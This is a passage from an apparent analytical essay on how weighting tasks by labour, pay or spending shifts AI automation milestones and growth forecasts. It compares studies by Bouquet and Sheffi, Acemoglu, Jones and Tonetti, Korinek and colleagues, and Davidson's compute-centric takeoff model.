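The nine-point gap may be inaccurate for two reasons. Bouquet and Sheffi divide each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to time, so the gap reflects only differences in pay between occupations. If employers value the exposed tasks within a job less than the others, the true gap would be smaller. Their sample also covers only 65.3% of US labour and 60.8% of pay, so the missing third pays about 21% more per hour than the work they include.

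The second problem doesn't seem to distort the totals much. Mouchel and colleagues averaged the 2023 scores over occupations with nearly all US employment and got 14.6% for chatbots alone and 55.7% with software included, close to the 15.0% and 57.0% in the smaller sample. When they gave half credit for tasks that need extra software, average exposure rose from 18% in the lowest-paid fifth of workers to 50% in the highest-paid. Weighting the five groups by the midpoints of their pay ranges, instead of by their number of workers, raises the national average from 35% to about 41%. With the same half credit, Bouquet and Sheffi's totals rise from 36% of labour to 41% of pay.

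### A few hundred tasks make up most of the work

Labour is spread very unevenly across tasks, and part of this unevenness is within jobs. In the average occupation, the three largest tasks take up 31% of the work and the five largest take up 46%, even though the median occupation has 19 tasks. The rest of the unevenness comes from the size of occupations, since a task in a job with millions of workers involves far more labour than one in a job with a few thousand.

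Bouquet and Sheffi ranked 8,491 tasks by the labour they take across the economy, and separately by the pay that goes to them.

| Largest tasks | Number of tasks | Share of labour | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 85 | 18.3% | 22.6% |
| Top 5% | 425 | 44.9% | 51.2% |
| Top 10% | 850 | 61.0% | 66.3% |

"AI can do 10% of task types" could therefore refer to very different shares of the work. If those were the 850 largest tasks, AI could do 61% of the work. If they were a random tenth of the list, the expected share would be 10%. If they were the smallest tenth, the share would be less than 4.4%, because the nine-tenths of tasks outside the largest group make up only 39% of the work.

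By the same arithmetic, AI could reach the milestone of 50% of pay by mastering only 5% of task types, if those were the ones with the largest shares of pay. It could also master 90% of task types and still be able to do only 39% of the work measured by hours, or 34% measured by pay. Neither extreme is likely, since AI doesn't learn tasks in order of size. But unless a forecast stated in task types also names the tasks, it places almost no limit on the amount of work involved.

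Some of this concentration comes from how O*NET divides up work. Most task statements appear in only one occupation, so the labour counted under each one depends on how broadly O*NET defines that occupation. If O*NET split its largest occupations into smaller ones with their own task lists, the top 10% of tasks would hold less of the total, even if everyone's work stayed the same.

### What nine points mean in years

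With software given full credit, as in the totals above, AI could speed up tasks that take 57% of labour and 66% of pay. If a forecaster sets the threshold at 66%, the exposed share measured by pay has already passed it, while the share measured by labour is still 9.3 points short. Dividing that gap by the yearly rise in the exposed share converts it to years. The rates in this table are illustrations, not estimates of actual progress.

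| Assumed yearly rise in the exposed share of labour | Delay when weighting by labour instead of pay |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.7 years |
| 5 points | 1.9 years |
| 10 points | 11 months |

With half credit for software, the gap shrinks to 4.7 points and the delays halve. With no credit, the gap almost disappears because the shares for chatbots alone are nearly equal.

At higher thresholds, the delay could be much longer. About 16% of US labour is cognitive work that GPT-4 rated unexposed, much of it managing or persuading people. If AI could speed up all of that work but none of the unexposed manual work, the exposed share would reach 73% of labour and 81% of pay. AI would then pass an 80% milestone measured by pay without any progress in robotics, but passing one measured by labour would require machines that can help with jobs such as cleaning, repairs and care.

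### Changing the ratings instead of the weights

Sensitivity tests by Mouchel and colleagues help in judging the size of this nine-point gap. The researchers had seven openly available AI models rate all O*NET tasks against the abilities of 2026 systems, and adjusted how they combined the ratings to fit records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They then varied how much credit they gave to tasks that need extra software or image tools, while keeping each task's share of its job fixed.

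| Credit for extra software or image tools | Average exposure, 2023 ratings | Workers in occupations above 50%, 2023 ratings | Average exposure, 2026 ratings | Workers in occupations above 50%, 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 5.5 million | 17.2% | 8.6 million |
| Half | 35.2% | 36.2 million | 25.6% | 30.1 million |
| Full | 55.7% | 74.1 million | 34.1% | 45.0 million |

Going from no credit to full credit raises average exposure under the 2023 ratings by 41 points, more than four times the gap between weighting by labour and weighting by pay. The share of workers in highly exposed occupations rises even more, from about 4% to 57%. This share depends on a cut-off, so a small rise in a large occupation's score can add all of its workers at once, while the average rises only in proportion to the score.

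The 2026 ratings put more workers above the cut-off than the 2023 ratings do when extra software gets no credit, but fewer when it gets half or full credit. The 2026 raters were more willing to believe that a general AI system could speed up a task by itself, but much less willing to assume that somebody would build special software for the task.

The information given to the raters also changed the count. Before the adjustment to Claude use, the seven models put 69.0 million workers in occupations above 50%. The number fell to 39.0 million when Mouchel and colleagues added news and research passages, facts about each workplace and instructions to identify the slowest part of each task.

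Exposure also rises more steeply with pay in the newer ratings. In the 2023 ratings, average exposure in the highest-paid fifth of workers is 2.8 times that in the lowest-paid fifth, and in the adjusted 2026 ratings it is 4.9 times. Weighting by wages would therefore raise the national total by a larger proportion with the newer ratings. Part of the steeper rise comes from adjusting the 2026 ratings to the behaviour of Claude users, who do mostly knowledge work. Without that adjustment, the ratio is 3.9.

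### Weighting across countries

A worldwide forecast needs weights for countries as well as occupations. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model rate 18,797 O*NET tasks for each of 124 countries. They counted a task as exposed if existing technology, including robots and ordinary software, could take over a meaningful part of it at a cost that made sense for typical employers in that country. With every task weighted equally, the exposed share ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

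A simple count can mislead where the mix of jobs differs greatly from that in the United States. In low-income countries, the exposed share is 56% for general office clerks and 7% for skilled farm workers, so the total depends heavily on how many people do each job. Garg and colleagues recalculated their figures for 91 countries, weighting broad occupational groups by employment. Rich countries were still more exposed than poor ones, but the totals for some countries changed noticeably.

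But employment weights can't correct ratings that don't fit the country. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks are exposed according to the US ratings but not the local ones, compared with 6.7% in other high-income countries. The local ratings are uncertain, since a second AI model agreed with the first on whether a task was exposed in only about three-quarters of cases. Even so, a global forecast that uses US ratings everywhere and changes only the employment weights probably greatly overstates the exposed share in poor countries.

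The choice between workers and wages matters more worldwide than within the United States, because pay differs more between countries. For example, two countries might have equally large workforces, with average pay of $60,000 and 57% of work exposed in the rich one, and average pay of $3,000 and 15% of work exposed in the poor one. These exposure levels are typical of high-income and low-income countries in the atlas, but the pay figures are invented. The exposed share of the two countries' combined work is 36% when weighted by workers and 55% when weighted by wages. If the share weighted by workers rose by 5 percentage points a year, it would take almost four years to reach 55%.

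### Why 47% of jobs became 9%

Economists argued about units of measurement long before language models. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9%, both for the United States and on average across 21 countries.

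Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET measures of obstacles to automation, such as the need for originality, persuasion or finger dexterity. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable, and added up the workers in those above 70%.

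Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only about a quarter of these clerks reported doing their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, predicted a new probability for each worker, and counted the workers whose probability was above 70%.

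The gap arises because Frey and Osborne applied the cut-off to whole occupations, while Arntz and colleagues applied it to individual workers. A different weighting of workers doesn't explain it, since both teams counted jobs and neither used wages. Suppose ten people share an occupation with a 75% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne would count all ten. If three of them had an individual probability of 96% and the other seven had 66%, the average would still be 75%, but Arntz and colleagues would count only three.

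The two teams also used different data and different statistical models. Regression predictions tend to cluster closer to the average than the original values, which by itself puts fewer people above a high cut-off. In a 2017 follow-up using US data, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn found that allowing for different tasks within occupations lowered the share at high risk from 38% to 9%. By that estimate, the change of unit accounts for most of the original gap, and the data presumably account for the remaining nine points. But both studies based their judgements about automation on the same 70 labels, so neither tested whether those labels were right.

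Both figures also measure something different from the share of work in an automation milestone. A worker with a probability of 69% adds nothing to either total, although AI might be able to do much of that worker's job. Two forecasters could agree on which tasks AI can do and still report very different shares of jobs "at risk".

### McKinsey's dates for half of working hours

The consultancy McKinsey avoids the cut-off by counting working time. In *A Future That Works* (2017), it divided jobs into about 2,000 work activities and estimated how long people spend on each. It judged that existing technology could automate about half of all working time worldwide, but fewer than 5% of occupations completely. In its central scenario, employers would have automated half of the period's working time by around 2055, give or take twenty years.

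After ChatGPT's release, McKinsey moved its forecast ten years earlier. *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023) puts the automation of half of today's work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey again weighted activities by working time, so the change came mainly from new assumptions about technology.

The 2045 date is for adoption, not just capability. McKinsey's model allows time for developers to turn a capability into a product, for the product to become cheaper than labour, and for employers to install it. Wages therefore affect the date even though the model weights tasks by hours. Automation pays off sooner where labour is expensive, so an hour of office work in Germany is likely to be automated earlier than the same hour in India, but both count equally once automated.

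In *Agents, Robots, and Us* (2025), McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in theory automate activities that fill 57% of US working hours, with 44 percentage points from AI agents and 13 from robots. By that estimate, the United States has already passed the halfway mark for technical potential, while the midpoint for worldwide adoption, as estimated in 2023, is still almost twenty years away. Bouquet and Sheffi's totals also give 57% of labour, but this is a coincidence, because they count tasks that AI could make twice as fast, not tasks that machines could take over.

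These figures come from a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, and outsiders can't rerun its model with other weights. Its estimates of what technology can do also aren't consistent over time. The 2023 report estimated that technology could do the work that takes up 60% to 70% of working time worldwide, which is higher than the later figure for the United States, even though AI had improved in between.

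A forecast of when half of all working hours will be automated also doesn't specify whose hours. Machines could take over half of everyone's day, or all the work of half the workforce. McKinsey's finding that few occupations are fully automatable suggests the first. The share of hours automated can also differ from the share of wages paid for those hours. If employers automate well-paid analysis before cleaning and care, automation will reach half of wages before half of hours. If they start with routine clerical and warehouse work, which pays below average, it could reach half of hours first.

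## Growth models that weight tasks by spending

AI could speed up tasks that take 57% of labour, or 66% of pay, but those shares alone aren't enough to calculate how much more the economy would produce. The standard models calculate growth by weighting each task by its share of spending. For small improvements, the calculation is a simple sum. Large improvements change the weights, and the results then depend heavily on how well one task can substitute for another.

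### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how cost savings in separate parts of an economy add up. Applied to tasks, his theorem is:

**gain in productivity ≈ sum over all tasks of (spending share × proportional cost saving)**

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If bookkeeping takes 5% of all spending and AI makes it 20% cheaper, that frees 1% of all spending for other uses, so productivity rises by about 1%. Spending is the right weight because the same percentage saving frees more money on a task that takes up more of the budget.

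The theorem holds when the economy is efficient and the cost savings are small, and applying it doesn't require knowing how easily one task can replace another. Firms will rearrange their work when bookkeeping gets cheaper, but if they were already spending their money well, a small rearrangement adds almost nothing to the gain.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives an example for 2030. Labour receives 60% of income, so a task's spending share is 0.6 times its wage share. AI affects 30% of work, people use it for 40% of the instances of that work, and it cuts the cost of each instance by about 36%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. The gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The result is the same whether AI does the work alone or helps a person do it, provided the cost falls by the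 same amount.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to make a much-debated forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024. He estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of work exposed to AI, the share of that work for which AI would be profitable within ten years, and the average cost saving. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), AI affects only about 5% of output in his calculation and raises productivity by 0.71% over the decade. Those two figures imply an average cost saving of about 14%.

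Multiplying these fractions together gives a small gain. In round numbers, if AI could help with a fifth of all work, using it were profitable for a quarter of that work, and it cut costs there by 14%, the gain would be 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.14, or 0.7%.

Acemoglu also argues that even this estimate may be too high, because the early experiments measured savings on easy tasks. An easy task, such as computing a tax return, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between the worker's actions and the result. Diagnosing a patient's cough is hard because the right answer depends on a lot of context, and it may not be clear for a while whether the diagnosis was correct. He expects AI to learn hard tasks mainly by imitating average human performance, so he applies a smaller saving to them. For illustration, if a third of the affected work is hard and AI saves only a third as much on it, the total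 falls by two-ninths, from 0.71% to 0.55%.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that some of Acemoglu's inputs were too low. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Acemoglu. A tenfold gap can come from small disagreements about the inputs, without any dispute about what kind of technology AI is, because the calculation multiplies the inputs. Making each of three factors 2.15 times larger is enough to produce it.

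Anton Korinek objects to dividing tasks into easy and hard. According to AI Frontiers, he thinks difficulty is a continuum that AI will keep climbing as developers add computing power and data. AI systems have passed medical licensing and bar exams, which is some evidence for this view, although exams have answer keys, unlike the treatment of patients. If Korinek is right, the 5% will rise, and multiplying the current figure by a fixed saving gives too low an estimate for the end of the decade.

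Weighting tasks by pay instead of labour has a much smaller effect on the sum. In Bouquet and Sheffi's data, switching from labour to pay raises the exposed share by about a sixth. The same proportional change would raise Acemoglu's 0.71% to about 0.83%.

Weights can't explain the widest disagreements either. Acemoglu's 0.71% is a ten-year total, or about 0.07% a year, while GDP grows by 18% a year in a scenario by Korinek. The yearly figures differ by a factor of about 250, not the 25 that AI Frontiers gives when it compares the two. Raising the affected share from 5% of output to 100% would increase Acemoglu's total only twentyfold. The rest of the gap would have to come from bigger cost savings, more capital or faster innovation.

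### When the savings are large

Hulten's theorem stops working when costs fall a lot, because spending moves between tasks. Economists usually describe this movement with the elasticity of substitution, written here as *e*. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be a task's share of spending in a base year, *c<sub>i</sub>* its current cost relative to that year, and *P* the current cost of a unit of total output. The task's current share of spending is

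**s<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> × (c<sub>i</sub> / P)<sup>1 − e</sup>**

where

**P = (sum over all tasks of w<sub>i</sub> × c<sub>i</sub><sup>1 − e</sup>)<sup>1 / (1 − e)</sup>**

If *e* is 1, spending shares never change and *P* is the weighted geometric mean of the costs. When a task gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if *e* is above 1 and falls if *e* is below 1, in which case tasks are complements.

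Suppose a furniture workshop has 100 workers, 50 designing and 50 assembling, and no other inputs. Anyone can do either job, and *e* is 0.5. New software then lets one designer do the work of 100, so design work costs 1% as much. The cost of a unit of output falls to (0.5 × 0.01<sup>0.5</sup> + 0.5)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.3025, of what it was, so the workshop produces 3.3 times as much with the same workers. Designing falls from 50% of spending to about 9%. Now 9 workers produce 18 times as much design work as before, and the other 91 do 1.8 times as much assembly. Most of the designers have moved to assembly because extra designs are of little use without people to assemble the furniture.

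If *e* were 1, half the workers would keep designing and output would rise tenfold. Hulten's sum gives the same tenfold rise if the saving is measured in logarithms and the weight stays at 50%. The elasticity hardly matters when the saving is small. If designing became 10% cheaper, output would rise by 5.3% with *e* at 0.5 and by 5.4% with *e* at 1.

The elasticity can also change dates. Suppose the cost of designing halves every year.

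| Output relative to the start | Years needed if *e* = 1 | Years needed if *e* = 0.5 | Designing's share of spending at that point, if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 3 times | 3.2 | 5.4 | 13% |
| 4 times | 4.0 | Never | – |

With *e* at 0.5, output approaches but never reaches four times its original level, even if designing becomes free. Both columns start from the same weights and technical progress.

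The example also shows why a forecaster has to say which year's weights a milestone uses. Software has taken over work that made up half the workshop's costs in the base year but makes up only 9% now. Someone looking only at current spending might conclude that software barely matters to the business, although it has more than tripled output. Someone still using the base-year weights would expect a further 1% cut in the cost of designing to raise output by 0.5%, when it would now raise output by only about 0.09%.

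Base-year weights are therefore suited to measuring how much of today's work machines can do, and current weights to estimating how much the next improvement will add. When tasks are complements, progress on tasks that machines already do moves a milestone stated in current spending further away, and only automating new tasks brings it closer.

Computers appear to follow this pattern. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US private-sector income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that businesses could use far more of it while spending a smaller share of their budgets on it.

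### Weak links and slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti build their forecast around weak links, which are tasks that limit total output because other tasks can't make up for them. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they set *e*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, down from 0.5 in the January version. They base this choice on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates also reflect firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on *e*. The evidence isn't settled, and Korinek and colleagues cite estimates both below and above 1.

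To show how strong the effect is, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could do some group of tasks at no cost at all. If the group has a spending share of *s*, output rises by a factor of

**(1 / (1 − s))<sup>e / (1 − e)</sup>**

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so making all of it free would raise output by 2% if *e* is 0.5 and by about 1% if *e* is 0.3. If all cognitive labour is a third of GDP, making it free would raise output by 50% with January's elasticity of 0.5, but by less than 20% with March's 0.3. Hulten's sum, with fixed weights, would give infinite output in every case.

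The weight matters more here than in Acemoglu's calculation. Cognitive tasks account for 80% of pay in Bouquet and Sheffi's data. If labour receives 60% of income, cognitive labour is 48% of GDP instead of a third, and making it free would raise output by 32% if *e* is 0.3 and by 92% if *e* is 0.5.

#### How much has already been automated

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in ChatGPT. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then had it judge, decade by decade, whether machines had taken over each task, with partial credit for partly automated tasks, and they averaged the answers with equal weights.

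The results for the US private sector differ sharply from capital's share of income, which in the model is the share of spending on tasks that machines do.

| Year | Tasks automated, by count | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

The United States passed the 50% automation milestone around 1970 if tasks are counted equally, but it still hasn't if they are weighted by current spending. Both results can be right because machines kept taking over new tasks while the tasks they already did became cheaper.

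Jones and Tonetti deliberately count tasks equally, because their equations already include each task's importance in its productivity. But the measured pace of automation still depends on how finely the work is divided. If ChatGPT split the routine parts of factory work into twenty entries and left "management" as one, the measured pace would rise even though nothing in the factory had changed.

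The problem interacts with another of their assumptions, that the tasks being automated at any time use at least as much labour, on average, as those that people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. People are slow at long calculations, so calculation used to take a lot of labour, and machines took it over early. The assumption is plausible for arithmetic, but less so if the list of tasks divides automated work into many small ones that each used little labour.

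With these inputs, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. (The figure in the January version, which used the higher elasticity, was 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen.) But if automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum advantage drops to 0.1 points a year. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key weak link in the results.

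#### The forecast

For the future, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which in turn produces better machines and more automation. Whether this loop eventually makes growth explode depends on a measure of feedback, which they approximate as

**feedback ≈ (people's yearly improvement at tasks + automation rate / (1 − e)) / yearly growth of output**

The automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, about 1.7% in the private sector. If people improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%, the feedback is about 1, the boundary between growth that settles down and growth that explodes. The feedback would be 1.3 with January's elasticity of 0.5, and less than 0.6 with March's elasticity and half the automation rate. Whether growth explodes in the model therefore depends partly on the automation rate, which is based on a count of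 tasks by ChatGPT.

Even so, the acceleration is slow. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. The January version put the gain at 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Its higher elasticity made growth somewhat faster, but in both versions the economy looks fairly ordinary for decades.

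The March version adds a case in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In this case, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In both cases, the long-run outcome depends on the last few per cent of tasks. With *e* at 0.3, if 5% of tasks could never be automated, making the other 95% free would multiply output by only about 3.6. But in the historical case, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether the last 3% or so can be automated.

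In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The author argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and that general-purpose robots will reach human level around 2030. Energy or materials might then limit growth instead. The author also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

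This objection is consistent with the equations. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines can do everything, so the disagreement is about when that happens. A century of automation is weak evidence about a technology that can learn new tasks without a new machine for each one. But the blogger's date for human-level robots is also an extrapolation, mostly from progress on cognitive tasks, and many of the remaining weak links are physical. The forecast may have changed again, since the post gives 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest case, which is higher than in the March version.

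Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the economic benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP but still help someone hack the financial system.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues look only as far as 2030 and do not forecast which path AI will take. They choose how much work AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it saves, then calculate the economic results. Charles Jones is also an author of this paper, but it sets *e* to 0.5. In the table, "work" means labour weighted by its share of pay in 2024.

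| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Share of all work automated | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

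The third row is the product of the first two. The fourth row divides that product by 62.4%, the share of workers in cognitive occupations, because Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects no other jobs before 2030. They class management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive. The fifth row leaves out work in which AI only assists a person.

In the extreme scenario, it is therefore accurate to say that AI affects 50% of work, does or helps with 48% of cognitive work, or automates 27% of all work. Only the last figure resembles an automation milestone, and it measures adoption as well as ability. No scenario of this kind could reach 80% of all work, because the scenarios assume no progress in robotics.

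Weak links have little effect over such a short period. In the extreme scenario, AI makes the work it touches about 2.2 times as productive, far less than the hundredfold change in the workshop. Hulten's sum gives a productivity gain of 15%, while the exact formula gives 13%. GDP rises by 32%, much more than productivity, because AI makes capital more valuable and investors supply 56% more of it. If the supply of capital responded less to higher returns, the GDP gain could be 21%.

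The weights do change, however. The tasks that AI automates in the extreme scenario made up 16% of all spending in 2024, but by the model's formula they make up only about 12% in 2030. Pay shifts even more. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%, and wages in other jobs are 34% higher. The cognitive share of the total wage bill falls from 62% to about 43%. A forecaster who weighted tasks by 2030 wages would find that AI could not do most work, largely because AI had made the work it could do cheaper.

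### Do employment shares understate cognitive work?

The 62.4% figure is a share of employees, but Korinek and colleagues define a task's weight as its share of the 2024 wage bill. In an appendix, they call the same figure, rounded to 0.62, the knowledge-work share of the wage bill. For simplicity, their model starts with equal pay, but real pay is far from equal.

Bouquet and Sheffi's totals give a rough correction. Cognitive tasks take 71.2% of labour and get 80.0% of pay, which means that an hour of cognitive work pays about 1.62 times as much as an hour of manual or care work. Applying that ratio to the two groups of occupations gives

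**cognitive share of pay = (62.4 × 1.62) / (62.4 × 1.62 + 37.6) = 73%**

The employment share therefore seems to understate cognitive work by about ten percentage points. This correction is rough because it applies a pay gap between kinds of task to a split between kinds of job. The true figure could well be higher, since the workers missing from Bouquet and Sheffi's sample are better paid than those in it.

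The effect on the extreme scenario depends on which of its assumptions stays fixed.

| Pay in cognitive jobs relative to other jobs | Cognitive share of pay | Share of cognitive work done with AI, if AI is used for 30% of all work | Share of all work done with AI, if AI is used for 48% of cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 62% | 48% | 30% |
| 1.62 times | 73% | 41% | 35% |
| 2 times | 77% | 39% | 37% |

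Korinek and colleagues set the affected share directly as a fraction of all work, so the third column follows their method. It implies that AI does about 41% of cognitive work in the extreme scenario, so the claim of almost half is too high. The last column applies to someone who starts from a belief about cognitive jobs, for instance that AI will do half of what office workers do. In that case, employment weights understate AI's share of the economy. They also understate the starting point, which Korinek and colleagues take from records of AI use. Weighting by pay would raise the share of work affected in mid-2026 from 14% to about 16%.

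The error has only a small effect on timing. If AI's share of cognitive work is held at its value in each scenario, weighting tasks by pay raises AI's share of all work by 0.7 percentage points in the modest scenario, 2 in the substantial one and 5 in the extreme one. The scenarios' curves imply that this share is rising by about 1, 6 and 13 points a year, respectively, at the start of 2030. The correction therefore brings a milestone forward by about seven months in the modest scenario and by four or five months in the other two.

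The pace of AI makes a much larger difference. The extreme scenario passes 12% of all work in mid-2028, a year and a half before the substantial scenario does, and the modest scenario is still at 4% in 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, though the median answers in their survey of US adults imply economic results close to the substantial one. Their model can't narrow the range because the user sets the speed of AI progress. Davidson's model instead estimates that speed from investment in computing power and better algorithms.

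## Models that put a date on full automation

Several forecasters estimate the speed of AI progress from computing power, or compute. They assume that a system trained with more compute can do more tasks, estimate how much compute it would take to train one that can do them all, and project when developers will have that much. Task weights change how much compute AI seems to need for 20% or half of all tasks, and so how long it appears to take to get from there to 100%, though 100% still means every task.

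### How compute becomes a date

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so Davidson works with effective compute:

**effective compute of the largest training run = efficiency of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent**

Forecasters measure growth in effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If algorithms become ten times as efficient and spending rises tenfold, effective compute grows by two orders of magnitude.

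Davidson built on "biological anchors", a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, then projected steady improvements in algorithms and hardware. Her forecast doesn't track the share of tasks AI can do, because it models only whether there is enough compute for transformative AI. Davidson's main addition was that AI can do some work before it can do everything, and that this work speeds up further progress.

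Davidson's median estimate is that AGI would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020. When he published this estimate in 2023, developers had done a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude less. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, closing that gap would take 23 years, until about 2046. Davidson's full model is much more complicated, but its dates also depend on the size of the gap and how fast it closes.

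### The gap between 20% and 100%

Davidson weights each cognitive task by its economic value in 2020. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of his model, defines that value as the task's share of output. He measures from the point when AI can readily automate 20% of tasks, weighted this way, a threshold he calls fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to pass a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Workers receive about half of the world's yearly output of $100 trillion, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

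Davidson then estimates how much more effective compute AI needs for 100% than for 20%. The evidence is weak and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest only one or two. The gap could exceed five if the hardest tasks require training in which each attempt lasts weeks instead of seconds. But a job's tasks are so entangled that automating only some of them is awkward, so an AI that can readily do a fifth of the work may be close to doing all of it. Davidson settles on four orders of magnitude, but considers anything from one to eight plausible. His best guess is therefore that AI reaches 20% at 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP.

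To estimate the speed, he starts with a toy model in which people do all the research. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest training run can't use a bigger share of the world's chips. The average is about 0.5, so growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

The full model adds feedback from AI's own work. If AI automates half the tasks in AI research, researchers can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the amount of research. Better algorithms and chips then let AI automate more tasks, but the tasks it can't do still hold research back. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks by value, after which spending on AI rises much faster.

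| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Toy model, with people doing all the research | 8 |
| Full model, without help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | About 3 |

The full model is slower than the toy model without help from AI because it includes more bottlenecks. The median run is faster than the best guess for two reasons. Davidson rejected combinations of inputs implying that AI could already do more than it did in 2023, which narrowed the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also allowed that AI research might be easier to automate than other work.

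All these figures describe what AI could do. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects the actual use of AI that people can control to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% in about ten years. Regulation, caution and resistance from workers would all slow adoption.

### Why 2053 became 2043

In Davidson's runs, the median year in which AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043, with a 10% chance of this happening before 2030 and at least a 10% chance of it happening after 2100 or never. The biological-anchors forecast used the same range of estimates for the compute AGI requires and had a median of 2053. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up progress before AGI arrives, and about two to faster growth in spending on training runs.

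Task weights can explain only part of those six years. They affect when AI passes the 6% and 20% marks, and therefore when it starts to help. The forecasts also have slightly different targets, since Davidson considers 100% of cognitive tasks a higher bar than transformative AI. If the targets matched, his date would be even earlier relative to Cotra's.

The difficulty of AGI matters more than the choice between the two models:

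| FLOP needed for AGI, with 2020 algorithms | Gap from 20% to 100% | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>33</sup> | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10<sup>36</sup> | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10<sup>39</sup> | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 |

When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement to about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP in his runs with varied inputs, the median year for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a different set of runs of the same model, which gives a median of 2045, two years later than the first set, with 3.6 years between 20% and 100% automation.

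### What ten percentage points are worth

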